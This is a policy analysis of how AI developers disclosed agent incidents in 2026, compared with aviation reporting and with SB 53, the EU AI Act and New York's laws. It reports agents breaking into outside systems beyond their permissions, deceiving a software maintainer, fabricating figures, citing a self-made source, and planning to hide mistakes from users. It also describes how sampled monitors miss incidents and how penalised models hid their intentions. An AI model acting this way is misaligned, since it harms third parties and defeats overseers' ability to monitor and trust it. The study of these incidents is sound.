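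*Reporting culture*, guidance from Finland's transport regulator Traficom, says that people usually begin by reporting other people's errors, then their own organisation's, and only later their own. It adds that in a healthy system most reports concern minor events. A rising number of reports would therefore be weak evidence of trust if most of them were complaints about other companies.

The latest full evaluation appears to be the European Commission's from February 2021, which covers 2015 to 2019. Consultants used trends from 2009 to 2015 and changes in traffic to estimate how many reports would have been filed without the regulation. The actual number was higher in every part of aviation subject to the rules, and reports were about 10% more complete. This is better evidence than a before-and-after count because it accounts for growth in flying, but other changes around 2015 could also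 have affected reporting.

The protection for reporters was less complete. The Commission began legal proceedings against 11 member states that had not appointed a just culture body, and closed one case after the country complied. Only a limited number of countries had agreed with their judicial authorities how courts and prosecutors could use reports, and some of those agreements left out important details. In much of Europe, a reporter therefore could not find out in advance what would happen if a prosecutor asked for the report.

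The effect on accidents is uncertain. In *Aviation safety* (2021), a news article announcing the evaluation, the Commission claimed that the regulation had contributed to an overall improvement in safety. The forecast comparison found only that more reporting may have contributed, and that it was impossible to be certain.

EASA also monitors the number of reports as an indicator of changes in Europe's safety culture, but its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) carries a disclaimer that the agency does not guarantee its data are complete.

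## What AI developers disclosed in 2026, when, and what followed

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as web browsers) broke into other organisations' computers and deceived people, mostly while companies were training or testing them. These were model failures rather than misuse, because no user had asked for the behaviour. An AI developer may never learn what its own systems have done, whereas a pilot who descends too early usually finds out. Developers often had to search their logs to find out what had happened, and then decide whom to tell.

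### The cases and their dates

Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, examined 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026, using theories from criminology. Most of the following cases are in their record:

- Hugging Face: in July, agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability.
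- Anthropic's tests: in four hacking exercises, Claude models from the rival developer Anthropic reached real organisations' systems, although their instructions said they had no internet access.
- UK tests: in trials by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unsanctioned actions, such as inventing people to deceive a software maintainer.
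- German wiki: OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers.
- Leaked key: an OpenAI model used a leaked access key while looking for earnings figures, failed to get them and made up nine values.
- Self-made source: an OpenAI model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it.
- Hidden mistakes: OpenAI models in training wrote notes instructing themselves to conceal mistakes from the user.
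- Medicare portal: an agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Case | Event | Brought to light by | Developer knew | Affected party told | Published | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10–12 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Already knew | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 6 days, 11 days |
| Anthropic's tests, first three | From April | Anthropic | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
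| Anthropic's tests, fourth | – | Anthropic | After its first scan | – | 9 September | – |
| UK tests | 25–28 July | AISI | – | – | 4 August | 10 days |
| German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Weeks before publication | – | 4 September | Over 2 months |
| Leaked key | 15 May | OpenAI | 25 May | – | 16 September | 124 days |
| Self-made source | October 2025 | OpenAI | 25 May | – | 16 September | About 11 months |
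| Hidden mistakes | From about late May | OpenAI | 9 July | – | 16 September | About 16 weeks |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | – | 84 days until the government was told |

Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates for OpenAI's three smaller cases, and Anadolu Agency dated Anthropic's earliest incident to April. A dash means these accounts give no date.

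The delay includes both the time before the developer notices an incident and the time it then takes to publish. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face break-in and announced the connection the next day. It published the hidden mistakes 69 days after discovering them, and the leaked key and the self-made source after 114 days. For comparison, European aviation rules give an organisation and its staff a total of six days to get a report to the regulator.

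The reporting inequality predicts this pattern. By 20 July Hugging Face had announced the attack and people were looking for the culprit, so the detection rate q was high and staying silent would have been risky. Nobody outside OpenAI was likely to discover that a model in training had hidden a mistake. But the attack was also far more serious than the other cases, which would lead any company to disclose it sooner. With so few cases, we can't separate the two explanations.

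When a company "knew" is also less certain than the table suggests. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, one OpenAI team noticed agents behaving badly in late May, about eight weeks before the announcement. The team's warning did not lead to an adequate response. Measured from late May, OpenAI's fastest disclosure looks much slower, although there was no break-in to disclose at that point.

### Who found what

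Outsiders found some of the most serious cases. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own servers, although its security system rated the first signals too low to alert the on-call team. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective exposed the German wiki and rebuilt its deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into the software package service RubyGems only after others had made it public, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Google also confirmed a case only after a press report.

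Anthropic found all four of its cases by reviewing its test records. OpenAI also found most of what it published on 16 September in its own records. Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

Outsiders can find an incident if it leaves a trace on their side, such as a wiki post or the false tip that went to police in Philadelphia, but they often can't tell who was responsible. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Hugging Face did not know which model had carried out the break-in when it announced it, and the matter had gone to the authorities before either company understood it. The developer has the logs that identify the agent, but it may not know that anyone was harmed. Some incidents therefore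 become clear only when both sides come forward.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

OpenAI knew about the German wiki before the researchers published their findings. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

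This explanation may be sincere. Nobody broke into the wiki in the usual sense, and an experienced security specialist might reasonably have classified the episode as spam. But workplace injuries also go unrecorded when someone decides that they needed only first aid. In a voluntary system, the company decides both how to classify an incident and whether that category is worth publishing.

Both big developers later changed how they described their worst cases. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security issue. By late September, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it attributed the attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". (Misalignment is the industry's word for a model acting against its developers' intentions.)

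In its first report, in July, Anthropic attributed its three incidents more to the test set-up than to the models, partly because the models had stated in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after running experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased. It changed its explanation of why the models had acted as they did, but not its account of what they had done. Someone who read only the July report would have classified these cases as faulty test environments, and a payment that counted only misalignment might have left them out.

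### The unseen remainder

Criminologists call offences that never reach the police the "dark figure" of crime. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the idea to AI incidents and argue that outsiders can't judge the problem from cases that developers chose to publish. They found several places where the first count was too low:

- Anthropic's first scan of its test records missed one of the four incidents.
- In the training runs behind two of OpenAI's published cases, its monitors looked at only 20% of the samples.
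- Hugging Face's first automated scan found a quarter of the stolen secrets that it later recovered by another method.
- Transluce, an independent laboratory, moved the earliest known agent attacks back from May to March, and possibly to November 2025.

If a later review found one incident that Anthropic's first scan had missed, the first scan caught at most three-quarters of the incidents. The reporting rate might be even lower, because the second review could also have missed some and Anthropic's monitoring does not cover all its internal use of Claude.

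If a monitor reads a random 20% of samples and recognises bad behaviour whenever it sees it, a one-off incident has a 20% chance of being caught, so about four go unnoticed for every one the developer finds. Behaviour that occurs in ten separate samples has an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). OpenAI's monitor still took six weeks to catch the hidden mistakes.

Minor injuries are the first to go missing from a factory's log, but a monitor that samples at random is most likely to miss rare events, however serious they are. It is more likely to miss an agent that breaks into a bank once than one that makes up statistics every day, although the bank itself may notice the break-in.

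Transluce searched the records of urlquery.net, a public website that OpenAI does not control. It found three cases between 25 May and 21 June in which agents doing ordinary data retrieval tried to exploit sites they could not query normally. All three attempts failed, so they were near misses, and the sites' operators may well not have noticed them. Transluce could link two of the three to OpenAI by their targets, tactics and timing. It also found the same pattern in activity from as early as 6 March. The case in which an OpenAI model created its own source came earlier, but that model uploaded a file and did not attack anyone.

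Most of the record still depends on the companies' own accounts. Lemieux and Abouzeid group their 18 incidents into 16 entries, ten of which come only from the developer, apart from press coverage in one case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was still reviewing Anthropic's four tests. Lemieux and Abouzeid also left out misuse by people and incidents known only through the press, so their incidents are the best-documented model failures and can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

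Only the British results include the total number of trials. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's 122 trials, or 8%. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35. AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, so the rate is a poor guide to what ordinary users experience. But a later test under the same conditions could show whether agents had improved, which a list of published cases can't do.

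AI developers can miss incidents without meaning to or being dishonest. An injured factory worker at least knows about the injury, but an AI developer has to build and pay for monitors before anyone can report anything. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without monitors reading the models' reasoning. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

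The models can also make incidents harder to see. In the hidden-mistakes case, one model wrote a note proposing to invent historical data and disclose this only if asked. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This resembles confidential reporting in aviation, although nobody has shown that the causes are similar.

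Penalising models for what a monitor can see may make the monitor less useful. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an experiment in which researchers penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning, and the models kept misbehaving but hid their intentions. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model also showed that the model's step-by-step reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour.

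OpenAI has not finished counting the outside organisations affected by its AI agents. In late September it said that reviewing the agents' logs would take months. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had by then notified dozens of organisations, including some that run government and university websites. OpenAI generally withholds their names where they need protection and lets them decide whether to go public. This is considerate to the victims, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many there are.

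### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must warn investors about material risks in their annual and quarterly filings, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings cover the harms that AI systems cause.

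They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They then sorted both incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. For 1,901 incidents they had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had warned of that type of harm beforehand and whether it did so afterwards:

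| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Alphabet had warned of the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. Across all the incidents, filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, meaning malfunctions or attacks on the technology, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news and democratic processes. System failures tend to cost the company money, while harms to society mostly hurt people outside it.

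The share of missed incidents depends on how finely risks are divided. It is 50% with 24 categories and 42% with seven broader ones. Even if a warning about any AI harm counts as covering every incident, the share is 26%, because in those cases the company had disclosed no AI harm at all. Two of Anthropic's Claude models did most of the sorting, but a human coder agreed closely with the main one on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

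Investors also learn much less from a warning that something might happen than from a report that it did. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI. Companies added details specific to the incident in only 1% of cases, and they themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents. Investors who read only the filings would therefore learn about almost none of them.

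That does not prove concealment. Annual reports aren't expected to list every bad chatbot answer, and these incidents were already public, mostly through the news. Because the study covers only public incidents, it can't measure those recorded only in a company's own logs. It may also provide little evidence about OpenAI, whose share listing had been delayed and which presumably files no annual report yet.

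Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies should also have to disclose harms to others, or that public authorities should make those harms costly enough to matter to investors. To support disclosure, they cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a company that must show investors its injury count has a new reason to record fewer injuries, so that fall needs the same checks as any other reported decline. Making AI harms expensive would have a similar drawback, since each harm a company found in its own logs would cost it more.

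### What disclosure cost

The first demands came within days of OpenAI's announcement. On 25 July the head of Hugging Face, Clement Delangue, wrote that he had asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Other AI executives wanted details that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to give journalists while the company was still investigating, as Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July. The brevity of the announcement increased the pressure on OpenAI to disclose more. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report on 26 August, 36 days after the first announcement.

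In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in, according to Axios. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC investigation is poor evidence that disclosure is punished, because Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

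The most serious consequence so far is a lawsuit by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued it on 16 November, 118 days after its announcement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He alleges that this created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

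OpenAI had already acknowledged in August that weak responses to early warnings had contributed to the attack and that its internal tests had lacked the protections its customers get. These admissions helped other developers understand what went wrong, but a plaintiff could also use them. American railroads face the same problem with injury reports.

Still, most of these consequences resulted from the attack rather than from OpenAI's disclosure of it. Hugging Face had published the break-in before OpenAI did, and a state with subpoena power could have pursued it anyway. Bonta's office also criticized OpenAI for not answering detailed questions about such attacks, which it said "may just be the tip of the iceberg."

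Incidents that no outsider could have found would best show how much disclosure itself hurts a developer. Anthropic's four tests and OpenAI's smaller cases come closest. The Los Angeles Times described California's suit as centring on the Hugging Face attack, not on a hidden mistake or an invented source. This is mildly encouraging for developers deciding whether to publish small failures, but those failures also did much less harm, and the suit is only one case.

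### What disclosure earned

The rewards for disclosure were mostly reputational. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised OpenAI for a post about problems with models it used internally, and noted that there were "many counter-incentives" to publishing such posts, as quoted by thezvi. Praise from a rival has some value because rivals have little reason to flatter, but it doesn't cover legal costs if a disclosure leads to a lawsuit.

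Others thought OpenAI had benefited. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the Hugging Face announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Announcing that a model is clever enough to break into another company also advertises the model. If that attracts customers or investors, the company's loss from reporting (B) could be small or even negative for spectacular incidents. It would stay positive for embarrassing ones, such as a model making up nine earnings figures. Nobody has measured this effect, and the months of legal trouble that followed make it doubtful that the attack was good publicity overall.

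Disclosure mainly benefited others, including competitors, while the developer that disclosed bore the burden of reporting. OpenAI argued that published cases can help other developers find the same faults in their own systems. Anthropic announced its first three incidents nine days after OpenAI's announcement, which is consistent with this, although Anthropic may already have been looking for them. In an update to its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike, and with METR and Redwood Research on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour.

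### The deadlines OpenAI set itself

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of cases from its own models. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. The company had often waited until it could combine several cases or add them to the documents that accompany a new model. It now intends to publish cases even before it has fully explained or fixed them.

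Any employee can flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, whether anyone outside was affected and whether to publish. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, each case goes into one of three tracks:

| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
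| Larger investigation | No fixed date |

The short deadlines would speed up disclosure. If the deadline had run from 25 May, when OpenAI discovered the leaked-key case, and the case had needed a minor investigation, OpenAI would have had to publish it by 10 June. It published it 98 days later.

The third track is the weak point because it has no deadline. According to Varghese, in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack, the year's most serious case, would have gone there. Some delay is justified because publishing the details of a break-in before the victim has repaired its systems could invite another. But OpenAI also chooses the track, so it could remove the deadline for an awkward case by moving it from the second track to the third. A better rule would require a short notice of the incident within a fixed time and allow the full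 account to follow later. OpenAI did roughly this for Hugging Face, though no rule required it.

The framework covers cases in which models act against their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It presumably excludes criminal use of a model that is working as designed, such as using it to write scam messages. Several of the six published cases did no obvious damage to anyone outside OpenAI, so the framework also covers near misses. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were neither a complete list nor a guide to how often such behaviour occurs.

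### Did they volunteer the information?

Developers published a great deal that the law did not require. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune that US transparency laws would not have covered these events. Anthropic announced four incidents that no outsider had exposed, including one it had missed the first time. It could easily have left that one out, since its first report had already satisfied most readers. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack a day after it made the connection. It later published cases of models lying in training, which outsiders would have found nearly impossible to discover.

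Critics can point to the dates of OpenAI's disclosures. OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks but acknowledged it only the day after researchers exposed it, and the RubyGems case also became public through others. OpenAI published the framework and the six reports 11 days after acknowledging the wiki. People inside the company had known about at least four of the six cases since May or early July, and it gave no sign in the meantime that anyone was about to publish them. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, and OpenAI said the wiki episode had shown that it needed criteria for cases that fall short of a security breach.

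The critics are mostly right about the timing of the disclosures, since outside pressure seems to have determined when OpenAI published. But the developers are mostly right about the content, since that pressure can't explain why OpenAI released details nobody had asked for. Anthropic's record fits the developers' account better, although only Anthropic knows how long before July it had been aware of its earliest incidents.

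The two readings also predict different things once newspapers lose interest. If developers publish because they think others should know, they should keep publishing reports. If they publish because someone is about to expose them, they should publish fewer, and outsiders such as Transluce and the wiki researchers should disclose a larger share of incidents. Outsiders can check this by recording, for each incident they uncover, whether the developer already knew about it and for how long. So far, the German wiki is the clearest case in which the developer already knew.

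## What AI developers are legally obliged to report

When TVA offered Stone & Webster a safety bonus, it used OSHA's definitions of recordable and lost-time injuries. A government or insurer that wanted to reward an AI developer for a clean record would probably borrow its definition from AI law in the same way, because a statute already defines an incident, sets a reporting deadline and names an office to receive the reports. The legal definition would then determine which events count against the developer. Under California's definition, the most developed in the United States, OpenAI's agents could break into Hugging Face without it counting against OpenAI.

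### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have stricter duties.

Frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), there are four kinds:

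1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

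A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as damage.

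The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. A dangerous situation in which nobody has yet been hurt can therefore qualify only if it involves deception of the developer.

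### The 2026 incidents, clause by clause

Most of the agent incidents of 2026 appear to fall outside all four clauses:

| Clause | Closest case | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Hugging Face, where agents stole secrets | Any known death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Hugging Face, an autonomous cyberattack | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control | Hugging Face, Anthropic's tests, the Medicare portal | Any known death or injury |
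| Deception of the developer | Hidden mistakes, Hugging Face | Clear evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk |

The second clause is the most frustrating because it was written with autonomous cyberattacks in mind, but the $100 million of computing power that the head of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to provide was only a tenth of the damage threshold. Since the Act does not define "materialization", a lawyer could argue that smaller harm counts once an attack of the relevant kind has happened, but this is a strained reading.

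The fourth clause is more open to argument. OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking, not on willingness to deceive OpenAI. But the clause also depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply found a hole in its defences, and on whether the break-in demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and neither is obvious. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state had concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

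The smaller cases are further from the reporting threshold. In the UK tests, an agent deceived a software maintainer rather than its developer. The models that hid their mistakes hid them from a user. A note about covering up an error hardly shows that the model has become more likely to contribute to 50 deaths, though researchers who fear that models will learn to deceive their overseers might see the concealment as an early warning. In the German wiki case, no one has described any deception of OpenAI, and no one was injured.

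The same problem arises with misuse. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued by the Governor in September, refers to multiple apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. If such an attempt fails, or the developer blocks the account in time, no catastrophic harm results and the developer is not obliged to report it. The state would presumably want to know about these near misses.

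### Confidentiality without immunity

Under the Act, a report needs only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Giving reasons is awkward for a developer that is unsure whether an incident qualifies, because it has to argue that its own event belongs in the worst category. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's.

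The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but Cal OES or the Attorney General may still pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the Act doesn't bar the office from using a developer's report as evidence. NASA generally keeps pilots' names from the FAA, but California protects the developer only from publicity, which reduces B (the loss from reporting) but doesn't eliminate it.

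The penalty for failing to report an incident is also small. A large developer faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that can be fined. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $250,000. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have the same duty to report but face no fine under the Act for ignoring it.

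The 15 days run from discovery, so a developer that never searches its logs never triggers the deadline. Two other requirements in the Act partly address this. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must also publish a safety framework that covers how they identify critical safety incidents, and they can be fined for breaking it. The framework requirement may also discourage developers from making ambitious monitoring or disclosure promises, because those promises become legal obligations and a vague framework creates less risk of a fine.

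### Who may speak up

An employee may know about an incident that their company decides not to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

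The remedies are fairly strong. An employee who wins in court can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with officers and directors each quarter. American factory workers, by contrast, depend on OSHA to take up their complaints under section 11(c).

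But the definition of an incident limits this protection as well. Suppose a member of OpenAI's safety team had wanted to tell the Attorney General about the German wiki in August. The episode was probably not a critical safety incident, so keeping quiet about it broke no reporting duty. Nor would 17,000 posts on a dormant website be easy to describe as a catastrophic danger. The employee would have had to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations of any state or federal statute.

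The new protections do not cover contractors or former employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrower eligibility to late amendments. The protections also exclude engineers who are not responsible for safety risks, although these engineers may be the first to see an agent misbehave. According to METR (2026), all California-based employees can still report breaches of SB 53 to a government agency under the general law.

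### The European Union and New York

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. The requirement normally covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The details are in a Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. Meta has not signed it, so it must show its compliance another way.

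According to METR, the Code's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report that includes the root cause and the chain of events. California requires a short first statement but no comparable updates or final report.

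A serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable under the Code even when nobody is hurt, so the Code comes much closer to covering the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents, and a five-day deadline would have given it until 25 July to tell the European AI Office. It is very unclear whether the duties cover unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, but METR reads the duties as binding on a company whose model "is or will be deployed in the EU". A developer whose unreleased model misbehaves in a test could plausibly argue either way.

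Article 73 of the same Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. It fits the 2026 agents poorly because most of them were being tested and were not sold for a listed high-risk purpose. The EU was also still phasing in its high-risk rules at the end of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 closely aligned the two, according to *The new frontier* from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's, but its law lacks California's whistleblower provisions. If the leaked key had been reportable, OpenAI would have missed that deadline by months. However, New York probably adopted the gaps in California's law along with its definitions.

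| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice (Article 55) | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status at the end of 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
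| Near misses | Only serious deception of the developer | Only if they amount to a serious security breach | As in California |
| Misuse | Only if it leads to catastrophic harm, or involves model weights and injures someone | If it causes one of the listed harms | As in California |
| Internal use | Yes | Unclear before release | As in California |
| Evaluations | Yes, except deception that the test was designed to elicit | Unclear before release | As in California |
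| Who receives reports | Cal OES, which may forward them | European AI Office | Department of Financial Services |
| Immunity for the company | None | None that METR lists | None that METR lists |
| Special protection for staff | Yes, for risk staff | Yes, under EU whistleblowing law | None comparable to California's |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and starting date as New York's. From 2028 it will also require a yearly independent audit. According to METR, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would apparently check for missing incident reports only to the extent that the developer's own framework covers them.

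### What the duties have produced

California does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information. We should expect to learn little from a low number. If an attack on another company by a swarm of agents was not reportable, a year with many incidents could still produce no reports.

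The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long study of SB 53 in November. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk bad rules if they act early and serious harm if they wait. The law is meant to help by making companies disclose evidence. They conclude that California still needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government, and that the state's early choices about how to triage this information will shape its approach for years. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so the study is informed but not fully detached.

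The evidence dilemma is a good argument against the present definition. If reports are meant to warn the government before a disaster, it makes little sense to require most of them only after someone has been hurt. As far as anyone can tell, the state learned about Hugging Face from the same public announcements as everyone else.

Most other governments are no further ahead. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information and may have missed confidential arrangements.

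AI developers in the United States have no general federal duty to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless the behaviour leads to a data breach, investor losses, consumer harm or another event that triggers an existing duty. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but this rule does not cover a model that lies in training.

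A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would create national duties and override the incident-reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that, in the version it discusses, the clause overriding the states could survive even if a court struck down the federal transparency duties. Developers might then not have to report to anyone.

### Proposals to widen the definition

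OpenAI asked for a broader law after the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would address the problem of developers who don't look for such conduct. It would also cover some near misses, because the conduct only has to be capable of exposing the information.

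OpenAI's wording would clearly cover Hugging Face, would probably cover Anthropic's four tests, and might cover the leaked key. It would leave out the hidden mistakes and the self-made source, because no outsider's security was at stake. Outsiders are also least likely to discover those cases, so a legal duty to report them would add the most.

In a September order, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI sent him proposals in October. The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* reports that both supported reporting cases in which models get around safeguards or exceed their authority. This would cover much more than OpenAI's earlier wording.

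The two differed on what else the state should do:

- Anthropic, on 15 October, proposed risk reports at least every six months, which would include models used internally if they were much more capable than the public ones. Independent evaluators would be paid from a common fund run by the state. The Attorney General could ask a court to suspend a model if independent review confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm.
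- OpenAI, on 20 October, proposed a yearly compliance audit, and separate technical reviews when serious risks arose in training, testing or internal use. Developers would have to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them.

Anthropic's suspension power could make developers more reluctant to report. An incident report might lead to a product being suspended for months, which would cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine. A state that learns of a dangerous model needs some way to stop it, and the requirement for independent confirmation makes reporting less risky. But the developer would have to decide whether to report before knowing what the reviewers would conclude.

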